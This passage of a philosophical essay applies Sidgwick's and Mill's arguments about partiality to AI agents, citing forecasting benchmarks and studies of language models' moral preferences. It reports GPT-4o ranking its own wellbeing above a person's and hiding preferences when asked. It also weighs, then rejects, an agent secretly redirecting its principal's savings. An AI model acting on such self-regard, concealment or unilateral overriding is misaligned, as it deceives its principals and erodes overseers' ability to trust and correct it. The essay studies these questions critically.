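It is also unclear which relationships create special duties. Lange describes a "voluntarist" objection to duties that people never agreed to, such as a grown child's duty to make large sacrifices for parents he didn't choose. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rationality and Moral Theory*, Jeske held in an earlier book that reasons of intimacy arise only in relationships people enter voluntarily. A man would then owe his parents nothing special merely for being born to them, though he might owe them a good deal if he chose to stay close to them as an adult. This would remove much of the first class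 of duties on Sidgwick's list, those that come from ties nobody chose.

Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, bases partiality on the individuals we are partial to. If a man's mother is lonely, her loneliness is his reason to visit. Their relationship is an "enabler", a background condition that allows her loneliness to count as a reason for him. Similarly, a concert ticket allows someone to go, but the music is the reason for going. On this account, partiality requires someone whose good matters and an agent who has the right relationship with her.

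Critics think Keller's account may wrongly imply that a lonely stranger has no claim on the man. If only a relationship can turn loneliness into a reason, she has none, but most people would say she has a weaker claim. One reply is that everyone has some reason to comfort a lonely person and that a relationship makes this reason stronger. Löschke (2014), in *Partiality, Agent-Relative Reasons, and the Individuals View*, also argues that Keller misdescribes agent-relative reasons, which apply to one person without applying to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jeske's recent book defends the relationships account against Keller's criticisms.

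### Agents with nobody of their own

On all of these accounts, gaining more knowledge, power or sympathy does not by itself end an agent's special duties. Suppose Hare's archangel has been a father for ten years. He spends 20 evenings helping strangers because they gain more from his company than his daughter does and she doesn't mind. On the relationships account, he would still have a reason to spend those evenings with her, and it might be strong enough to justify staying home when strangers would gain only slightly more.

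An archangel who had just arrived, with no child, friends or projects of his own, would have no special duties. Neither would an AI agent that had no relationship of the relevant kind with the people it serves. Sidgwick would largely agree about the archangel, so both sides could tell the archangel to help whoever needed it most.

A utilitarian and someone who accepts the relationships account could disagree about whether a person should make friends. The utilitarian would ask whether his friendships would make people happier than spending the same time on strangers would. The other could say that he owes nothing to a friend he hasn't made, but that once he makes one, he can't drop her merely because someone else would benefit slightly more.

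The three accounts may also disagree about people with weaker ties. Suppose a nanny has looked after a boy for six years but has always thought of it as just a job. Raising him isn't one of her ground projects, so the projects account gives her no special permission to favour him. On the other two accounts, she has a reason that a passer-by lacks to comfort him when he is frightened, but only if six years of paid daily care amount to the right kind of relationship.

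The projects account comes closest to relying on a human limit. Williams's argument works because people can't give up everything they care about and still find life worth living. An agent who could drop any project without losing interest in life would not have this excuse for favouring her own. But on the relationships account, a mother who could abandon her children without becoming any less content would still owe them just as much, because she would still be their mother.

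## How far AI agents share the limits of knowledge and power

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks with many steps on someone's behalf. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A man might ask an agent to find a care home for his mother, and it could read inspection reports, write to six homes and book two visits before he looks at its work. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text.

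*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should act on behalf of three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the businesses and individuals who build products with Claude, and the people who use those products. Claude should also consider the interests of other people, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing them. An agent that divides a job among other agents can itself be their principal.

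An AI agent acting for someone favours that person from the start, as a solicitor favours her client. Mill and Sidgwick gave different reasons for partiality, some of which depend on how little people know and can do. They thought that people lack the time and foresight to work out the effects of every act, that they know their own and their families' needs best, and that most people can do much good for only a few others.

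An AI agent could be free of some of these limits but not others. It might know how floods usually affect tradesmen but be unable to predict the next flood. Even if it could also predict the flood, it might not know what a particular carpenter needs.

### General facts and the time to use them

Mill thought that people can act without long calculation because they have studied beforehand, as Christians read the Bible before they need its guidance. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it is used, and an agent can look up more in seconds. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one forecasting question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. The author, who works with the firm that built the agent, thinks a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour.

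People tend to know less about the needs of those who live farther away, which is one reason to help people close to home. This reason is weaker for an AI agent. A mother who wants to help a family abroad may have no idea what they lack, but an agent can find out in minutes what tools cost there and which charities work nearby, about as easily as it could for a family in the next street. The agent will probably still know less about people who write little and whom few others write about, so it may know a great deal about Tokyo and very little about a village ten miles from its principal.

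Mill also valued rules because they save time, but an agent needs them less for that. Anthropic generally prefers to train Claude to use good judgement, and compares it to an experienced professional trusted to work without a rigid checklist. But the company thinks firm rules make sense when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The second reason is close to one Mill gave. The third resembles his worry that people talk themselves into exceptions, though here strangers may try to talk the agent into them.

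### Forecasting tournaments

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is an online platform where people predict public events, and the cup's hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The entrants who stayed closest to the true answers for longest scored the most points. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth.

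The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Telling the Future describes the cup's results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, FutureEval. In its spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten of the platform's professional forecasters, known as Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared the result with the Pros' combined forecast.

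*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest round and gives the earlier scores. A score of 0 would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Round | Bot team's score | Were the Pros ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
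| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the teams had almost closed by 2026, but either team could still have been somewhat better, since the 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual Pros also did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, though only four did in the summer.

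The other main comparison is with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters were 60 days in advance. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark.

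Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared human forecasts collected in 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026.

The benchmark's prediction-market questions, on which one AI system ranked above the superforecasters, raise a separate doubt. The benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests, though the leading system and the superforecasters both came close. A high score on these questions may therefore show little more than an ability to judge when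 to keep the market's forecast.

The best AI forecasters are probably about as good as very good human forecasters on questions that will be answered within months, but most of them are specialised systems. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

So the foresight of the best current agents is still limited in roughly the way a human expert's is. The price of a forecast has changed more. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A father wondering how a choice will turn out could never have hired a team of experts, but he can spare a few dollars and ten minutes. Lack of time is then a poor reason for him to follow a rule without checking it, although the forecast may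 still be wrong.

### Predicting what an act will do

A utilitarian choosing between a friend and a stranger needs to know what will happen if he helps one of them, and what would happen otherwise. Astral Codex Ten explains why this is harder than predicting something like the price of oil in September, and why success in forecasting tournaments may not carry over to it.

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters.

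Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of an act. Suppose that young people whose fathers pay them an allowance are more likely to have a good job at 25. Fathers who can afford an allowance usually know more employers and can also afford a good school, so the allowance may have nothing to do with it. A father needs to know what the allowance itself does. An AI could estimate this by making forecasts for many combinations of income, schooling and connections, changing only the allowance each time. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published evidence of how well it works.

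Such forecasts are difficult even to test, because nobody can watch the same child grow up twice. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. This should show whether AI systems can separate causes from coincidences at all, though a game is much simpler than a family.

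Forecasting over long periods is another difficulty. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, but a woman choosing a home for her elderly mother has to think years ahead. A forecaster at Mantic, a British company that builds AI forecasters, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over such periods, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

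Some of this ignorance may be impossible to remove. In 2010, the computer scientist Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3–6%, perhaps because the rest was chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Reeves's argument but disagrees with it, partly because sports leagues deliberately keep matches unpredictable, and gives about 70–30 odds that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans. If Reeves is right, part of what Mill regarded as a human weakness is a feature of the world, and any agent would need rules to cope with it.

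However, poor foresight alone is not a reason to favour family and friends. Mill's argument for rules applies to anyone who predicts badly, whoever they are helping. Sidgwick, by contrast, relied on people knowing more about those close to them than about strangers. An agent that knew equally little about everyone would have no such reason to prefer anyone.

In the earlier example, a man had a free hour, and the right help would be worth 10 units to his friend and 15 to a stranger. Even if he was sure to follow through, he could expect to do more good for his friend because he knew her needs better. Suppose an AI agent has a 50% chance of giving the right help, whichever of the two it chooses. It can expect to produce 5 units for the friend and 7.5 for the stranger, so it should help the stranger, even though it knows less than the man does.

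### What one person needs

Sidgwick pointed out that a father learns what his child needs partly because he cares about her, but an AI agent often has only a few typed sentences to start from. Many agents can't see faces or gestures, which Bentham thought less deceptive than words.

Anthropic gives examples of how little a model may know about the people it is helping. Someone who asks for a word meaning "happy" may want one word or a choice of several. A user may be a child even though a business has told Claude that all its users are adults. A business may also give instructions without reasons, as when an airline tells Claude never to discuss the weather. Anthropic wants Claude to respond as a new employee would, by assuming that the airline probably doesn't want to appear to predict delays. But a new employee can ask a colleague, and after six months she will probably know the reason.

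Knowledge of particular people can matter even in a task full of statistics. In fantasy football, players choose a team of real footballers and score points for how they perform. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) compared seven teams run on chatbots' advice with human players' teams over eight rounds. The chatbots averaged 499 points, close to the human average of 502 but about 75 points behind the top 1,000 human players. A former champion thought the models went wrong most often over injuries and managers' decisions about whom to rest. Seven teams are too few to prove much, but the champion's explanation suggests that the models lack the kind of knowledge a father has when he knows that his son always claims to be fine.

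An agent with access to someone's diary, messages and medical records might know her needs better than her brother does. It would then have Sidgwick's kind of reason to help her before a stranger, although its knowledge would come from her records rather than from affection. Whom the agent knows best would also depend on whose records it can read, so if she cancelled the service and her neighbour signed up, it would soon know the neighbour better.

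Agents also have trouble checking what people tell them. Anthropic warns that people may impersonate it to manipulate Claude, so Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Claude should also treat instructions in an email or web page as information about that email or page, not as orders. An insurance assessor can be fooled too, but he can visit the workshop and see whether the tools are under water.

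This gives an agent some reason to put its principal ahead of strangers. In the earlier example, the carpenter's ten pounds would produce 25 units of happiness if he spent it on a holiday with his daughter, and 43 if he replaced a flooded stranger's tools. Suppose an agent manages his savings and has only the stranger's email as evidence, and the money does no good if the story is false. The agent should send the money only if the story is more than about 58% likely to be true. River records might be enough to settle whether the story is true, so this reason for partiality depends on how much the agent can check.

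### One copy and all the copies

Mill thought that only one person in a thousand has regular chances to be "a public benefactor", and that everyone else can usually consider only the few people their actions affect. Whether this reasoning applies to an AI agent depends on what we count as the agent.

Anthropic allows businesses to confine Claude to a single use, such as answering questions about lost luggage. An agent confined in this way affects one traveller at a time and may have no way to change a ticket or send anyone money. It has less power than a check-in clerk, who can lend a passenger her phone.

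But the same model can do thousands of such jobs at once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, hopes that many copies of it working on their own might compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. Even without scientific breakthroughs, a small habit in a popular model could affect the public. If the model always suggested helping relatives before giving to charity, it might change how a great many people spend their money. If we count all the copies as one agent, that agent is either a public benefactor in Mill's sense or a danger to the public.

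Suppose a clinic has twenty cancelled appointments a day that would otherwise go unused. An agent rings the clinic repeatedly every morning to get one for its principal. An earlier appointment is worth 5 units to the patient, and each agent's calls take up staff time worth 1 unit. If only one agent does this, people are 4 units better off. If a thousand do, they still fill only twenty appointments, worth 100 units, but take up staff time worth 1,000 units, leaving people 900 units worse off.

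Each agent might reason correctly about its own calls and still contribute to this result. Mill's answer for human beings was to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A person who asks this is usually imagining something that won't happen, because most people will do something else. Copies of one model that receive similar instructions will probably make similar choices, so their answer to the question comes much closer to a prediction.

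A single copy usually can't see what the others are doing, so it is badly placed to ask the question. The developer or the business that deploys the model can see much more, and could set a limit of one call a day and leave each agent to look after its own principal within it. This resembles Mill's division of labour between the astronomers who correct the almanac on land and the sailors who use it at sea. The people who write the rules for all the copies have to consider public utility, as legislators do, even if no single copy needs to.

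Distance hardly limits an agent that works by email. It can write to a clinic in Nairobi as easily as to one in Leeds, though it can't hold a patient's hand in either. Time limits it less than it limits a person, because a company can usually run a second copy to help a stranger while the first helps a friend. But the second copy costs money to run, and if both people need the same hospital bed, only one of them can have it.

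An agent's narrow permissions also differ in kind from human weakness, because somebody chose them and could change them. A business can explain that its agent helps only its own customers because the agent has no power to help anyone else, but that lack of power can't justify the restriction that caused it. The business needs another reason, such as that its customers paid for the service. One reason Anthropic gives for keeping AI systems under human control in general is that current models may have mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a poor understanding of their situation.

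### The likeness to an archangel

A fast, well-read AI agent may seem like an ideal observer, or Hare's archangel, who sees at once what every act would lead to. The comparison is reasonable for general facts, since no human has read as much.

AI agents fall short of the archangel in foresight. AI forecasters roughly match the best humans over a few months, which is far from seeing everything at once. Astral Codex Ten proposes the word "ultraforecasting" for predictions far beyond human ability. Such forecasting would bring an agent closer to the archangel, but the post is predicting what future systems will do. Tournaments also provide the questions, whereas the archangel has to think of everything he could do as well as what would follow.

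The father with a hundred free evenings needed to know how many he could spend away before his daughter stopped relying on him. An agent could tell him how children usually react to an absent parent, but unless it knew his daughter well, it couldn't tell him her limit, which is what his choice depends on. Telling the Future notes that AI forecasters, like human ones, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. A father who followed an overconfident agent's advice could make the mistake that Hare warned fallen archangels about.

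Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. An archangel would not need that instruction, because his confidence would always be justified.

Mill set a less demanding standard. He wrote that when a person's own happiness conflicts with other people's, utilitarianism requires him to be as impartial as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". Mill's description mentions only what the spectator cares about, so the spectator can be ignorant. An agent could therefore in principle meet this standard with poor foresight, and even perfect foresight would not guarantee that it did.

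## How far AI agents share limited sympathy, self-interest and affection

Mill's spectator had to be disinterested and benevolent. Whether an AI agent could be either depends on what it tends to choose rather than on how much it knows. Nobody knows whether AI agents feel anything, but we can still test whether the premises about motives apply to them, because those premises concern how reliably someone will help people she isn't attached to.

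### Motives an agent need not have

Sidgwick thought that most people work hardest when they themselves gain from the work. An AI agent that fills in a tax return gets none of the refund, so it has no such reason to work harder for one person than for another. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, argued that an AI assistant could be more loyal than a doctor or a lawyer because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. They left open whether future systems could have interests of their own, but suggested that assistants probably should not have them.

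A selfless AI agent can still serve the self-interest of the company behind it at its user's expense. For example, a shopping assistant may put the kettles that earn the company the most money at the top of its list, while the shopper assumes that those are the best ones.

Sidgwick thought people would not make enough sacrifices to help others unless others generally repaid them. An agent does not need repayment, but the people it deals with do. If a nurse's agent persuades a colleague to swap shifts with her, it should remind her to return the favour, or the colleague may refuse next time.

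The premise about narrow affection fits AI agents least well. Sidgwick thought most people would feel only a weak kindness for mankind if they suppressed their love for a few. An AI agent has no family attachments to suppress, and its developers could in principle train it to give everyone's interests equal weight. But language models learn from text written by people, most of whom favour some people over others, so they may have picked up human partiality without the limits that partly justify it in humans.

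### Agreement with impartiality in principle

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave fifteen language models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire designed for people. Each model rated its agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Five concern impartial beneficence, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could greatly help others. The other four concern instrumental harm, for example that innocent people must sometimes die so that more can be saved. Because the wording of instructions affects models' ratings, the researchers used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, ran each ten times and averaged the results.

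These are some of the mean ratings, with those of a sample of 282 people for comparison:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Fourteen models answered questions on impartial beneficence consistently enough to be scored, and eleven scored above the human average. Larger models tended to score lower, and two of the strongest at the time scored below the human average. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are poor evidence about current ones.

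Most of the models also rejected instrumental harm more firmly than people did, so a high score doesn't make a model utilitarian. An impartial model could also get a low score. Sidgwick, for example, counted everyone's happiness equally but might have disagreed with the statement about money, because he thought that rich people should not in general give all their spare wealth to the poor.

The benchmark also includes ninety newer statements, a few of which appear in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). One is that people allocating aid should value the wellbeing of distant strangers as much as that of their neighbours. A model's agreement could express the view that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, which Sidgwick believed, or the view that people should never put their neighbours first in practice, which he denied.

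### Unequal weights in forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a less direct method. They made models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and worked out from the choices how strongly each model preferred each outcome. For *N* lives in country *X*, they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

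where *a* and *b* are numbers estimated separately for each country. An exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that scores the same as a given number in the other. Suppose that *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, ten American lives would then score the same as one Japanese life.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had roughly this exchange rate. Its choices also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, Chinese lives above American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

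None of Sidgwick's grounds supports these weights. GPT-4o has no kinship with people in Japan, and they don't depend on it more than Americans do. Its preference resembles the racial claim on Sidgwick's list, since both rank people by group, regardless of what they need or expect.

The curve itself seems to conflict with counting each life equally. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much to the score as going from 1 to 10, although it saves 90 more people rather than 9. This may partly reflect the method, since the scores come from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, and a model may pick 100 lives over 10 no more consistently than it picks 10 over 1.

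Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model faced the same choices with no particular task, and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these conditions was about two and a half times the lowest. The ranking of lives in different regions was among the least stable results.

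Claude's choices about AI systems also changed with the task. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where that death could occur. In the video script it did so for two regions, and in the other three settings for none. A father's preference for his daughter doesn't depend on whether he is writing a letter or an essay, so priorities this unstable aren't much like loyalty, though they aren't impartial either.

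### Judgements about family

Questions about lives in distant countries are a poor test of the partiality that Mill and Sidgwick discussed. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, came closer to testing it by changing who was affected in a set of moral dilemmas. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. In the altered version, the hostages are "your family". The researchers tested 22 models on 178 such pairs.

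The models were generally more likely to choose the act that broke a moral rule when the person at risk was a relative. Most of the shifts in the study were between 5 and 15 percentage points. On average, family ties affected the models less than a reminder of the act's good results or a vivid description of suffering. In a small survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect of the three, about 12 points.

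*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks what a witness should do about a crime when the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers combined these relationships with four levels of seriousness and asked six models three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it? Each model answered all 1,296 prompts three times.

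In every model, the median rate of "yes" answers to the first question, whether it is right to report the crime, was above 90%. The models predicted that people would report far fewer crimes, especially when the culprit was close to them. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary but that people don't do it, because loyalty holds them back. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were closer to what they had called right.

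The researchers treat this as a lack of social sensitivity. Mill might not have agreed, since he thought people approved of favouring one's family only where this violated no other duty, and hiding a burglary usually violates one. The third question is also odd, because the culprit is the witness's brother or friend. A model has no brother, so it may have answered as an outsider would.

### From answers to conduct

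All five studies collect answers, and an agent's conduct could differ from its answers. None of the researchers gave an agent a budget and watched whom it helped. Mazeika and colleagues asked some open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option that had scored highest in their earlier choices, which shows some consistency between the two kinds of answer.

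People often act differently from how they answer moral questions because they are weak or selfish. A man may tell a researcher that strangers matter as much as his son and then leave his son everything. An agent's conduct may instead differ from its answers because its job is to act for a particular person. Even if a model gives perfectly impartial answers, an agent built on it will still call the clinic for the person it works for rather than for the sickest person in town.

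Developers may also be able to change unequal weights. Sauter and Schirmer made a model more or less sensitive to context by altering its internal activity as it ran, and Mazeika and colleagues propose training models to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. If such methods work well enough, a model's narrow sympathy is a poor reason for giving it a partial rule. The same was true of the prejudiced townspeople, because they could have learned to follow a better rule.

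### Affection without a friend who feels it

Sidgwick also counted the pleasure of helping someone one loves. In the example of the man with a free hour, this pleasure made helping his friend the better choice. If an AI agent knew both people equally well, always followed through and took no pleasure in helping, then on the same figures it should help the stranger.

A widower who tells a chatbot about his day can find it comforting whether or not the chatbot feels anything. *Love for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) cites research that found companion chatbots reduced loneliness, and other research that found harm from emotional dependence and from sudden changes to the system. A utilitarian would count both effects, as well as any contact the widower loses with friends because he talks to the chatbot instead.

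Sidgwick's point that affectionate help is less likely to make people idle is weaker for help from AI agents. A student who studies harder to avoid disappointing an aunt who helps her may work no harder for a revision chatbot than for a textbook if she believes the chatbot can't be disappointed.

Affection also does less to single people out when the friend is a machine. A woman can have only a handful of close friends, so each has a claim on her that most people lack. A popular chatbot may have a million users who are fond of it. Their fondness is a reason to treat each of them well, but not to prefer one to another who is equally fond of it.

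### Partiality by design

Cochinescu's paper, dated October 2026, proposes giving conversational agents a preference for users they know. He suggests that people won't feel they matter to a system that treats everyone alike, though he presents this as a hypothesis and didn't test it on people. His design guarantees every user a basic level of service. The system then divides a fixed surplus, which includes longer replies and more messages that it sends unprompted, according to each user's weight:

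weight = trust × (1 − e^(−*d*/12))

Here *d* is the number of messages the user has sent. Trust is a number from 0 to 1 that rises by at most 0.04 with each message, and rises more if the message is long or mentions something from earlier conversations.

In Cochinescu's example, a user with 40 messages and a trust score of 0.8 has a weight of about 0.77. A newcomer with 4 messages and a trust score of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.03, and a third user has a weight of 0.25. Out of eight unprompted messages, the first user gets six, the third gets two and the newcomer gets none, though all three still get the basic service.

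Cochinescu adds conditions to prevent abuse. The company must tell users about the preference and reduce it if they show signs of dependence. It must never base the preference on how much a user pays or how profitable the user is to retain. Cochinescu implemented the basic service and the cap on the surplus but left the other conditions to whoever deploys such a system. He works on a commercial companion app, so he knows the business's temptations but also has an interest in its acceptance.

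He tested the design with a very small language model and scripted users. The system treated known users differently from strangers, but in the largest test, about nine tenths of the difference remained when he swapped in another user's history. Most of the difference was therefore a preference for anyone with a history, rather than for a particular person.

A designer who adds partiality to a system that doesn't need it can't defend it by citing limited sympathy. He needs Sidgwick's other grounds, mainly the happiness people get from feeling preferred. Suppose an extra message would give 3 units of happiness to a long-standing user and 5 to a newcomer who has just lost his job. Sending it to the long-standing user does more good only if being preferred gives her more than 2 additional units.

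The formula can't make this comparison, because a user's weight doesn't depend on need. Cochinescu's design gives everyone the small services that common-sense morality requires, but it doesn't give people in distress the extra help that morality requires for them. The design also rewards people who write long messages, although Cochinescu points out that close friends often write shorter ones.

### People who rely on an assistant

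Sidgwick's argument from expectation doesn't depend on the agent's feelings. Suppose the carpenter's agent looks after his savings and has confirmed that the flooded stranger's story is true. On the earlier figures, replacing the tools would do 18 units more good than the holiday. If the agent sends the money without telling the carpenter, he loses the holiday and discovers that the agent was not working for him.

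Sidgwick pointed out that other people who hear about it will also feel less secure, and with an AI agent this effect could be very large. One steward's dishonesty is weak evidence about other stewards, but anyone who uses the same model as the carpenter has good reason to think her own agent would do the same.

Much of the harm comes from acting without telling the customers. If the company had announced that its assistant would send a tenth of everyone's savings to flood victims, the customers who signed up would have expected it. So this ground supports doing what people have been led to expect, and it favours the principal only because people now expect an assistant to work for its user.

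Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of long-term assistants owe users fiduciary duties, the kind a trustee owes to the person whose money she manages. The developer controls the assistant's behaviour and memory, while users come to rely on decisions they can't inspect. Lange also argues that a developer who designs an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user thereby undertakes to act in the user's interest, whatever the small print says.

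He derives four duties from this:

- Loyalty requires the developer not to put its own interests ahead of the user's.
- Care requires it to look for harms that users can't see for themselves, such as a dependence that grows over months.
- Good faith requires it to change the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship users have invested in.
- Candour requires it to tell users about important changes, preferably in advance.

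Even if an AI agent is selfless, the company that provides it still has its own interests, and loyalty deals with those. A company that earns more when people talk to its assistant for longer has a reason to make the assistant agree with them when it should disagree. Lange thinks the company must remove this conflict of interest or, failing that, keep it from influencing decisions that affect users. If the company can do neither, it must stop the activity.

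A developer can breach Lange's duties without hurting anyone. Similarly, a trustee who puts the fund's money into a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds. Sidgwick, by contrast, would have to find some harm or risk of harm. He could say that beneficiaries can't tell good self-interested decisions from bad ones, so a strict rule against all of them does more good than judging each case.

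The argument also supports only limited partiality. It protects the user from the developer, but Lange leaves conflicts between users' interests for later work. The argument does not settle how much an assistant may impose on other people for its user's sake. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has arranged an anniversary dinner with his wife and a dinner with the secretary-general for the same evening, and his assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

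Russell's remedy is to have the assistant weigh the consequences for everyone. Aguirre and colleagues think a truly loyal assistant would already consider other people, because its user cares about them. They acknowledge that this fails when the user doesn't care about others, and suggest a minimum weight for other people's interests that no user can remove. Sidgwick would have another reason for this minimum, since the other passengers also expected to arrive on time.

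### An AI that departs from accepted rules

Sidgwick considered exempting people of unusual intellect or character from common-sense morality, but he had reasons for caution. Those reasons apply more strongly to an AI agent that felt equal concern for everyone, or behaved as if it did, than to the doctor who sends her money abroad. Such an agent might seem to qualify for the exemption, which would let it put strangers before family and friends.

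The doctor is one person, and some exemptions are safe only because few people use them. If a developer exempts a model from an ordinary rule, thousands of copies may act on the exemption the same day, and a mistake could make thousands of families miss a holiday rather than just one family.

People may also copy the agent. Suppose a popular assistant tells parents that strangers' children have as much claim on their evenings as their own children do. The advice may be based on an agent that helps strangers as reliably as it helps anyone else. A tired father who follows it may stay away from his daughter and then do nothing for the strangers. He would probably have done more good under the old rule of putting her first.

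Sidgwick also allowed that it might be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. Suppose a thousand copies of the carpenter's agent each redirect a holiday fund and do 18 more units of good, a gain of 18,000. If the public finds out, 100,000 users lose one unit each because they can no longer trust their assistants. Secrecy is then worth the risk only if the chance of discovery is below 18%. The chance would probably be higher, because companies can keep records of what their agents do and a thousand families would have reason to ask about their missing savings.

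Secrecy would also remove the best protection against error. Outside observers could not easily tell an agent that breaks a rule for everyone's good from one that is malfunctioning, or from one whose developer profits when it breaks the rule. A company that claims its product is too impartial for ordinary rules deserves the same suspicion as the groups Sidgwick described, who relax a rule for themselves.

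Sidgwick thought utilitarians had a duty to improve the rules, and an agent can still help with this by giving reasons openly. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an assistant that thinks a request is wrong could ask the user to reflect and then wait for instructions. The carpenter's agent could tell him about the flooded tools, explain what ten pounds would do, and leave the decision to him.

Waiting for instructions isn't always enough. If a landlord tells his agent to reject every applicant of another race, the agent would do serious harm by obeying, even in a town where most landlords do the same. Sidgwick's caution counts much more against deceiving the landlord by secretly changing his list of applicants than against refusing openly. If the agent refuses openly, the landlord knows what it won't do, and bad customs end, as Sidgwick said, only when individuals refuse to follow them.
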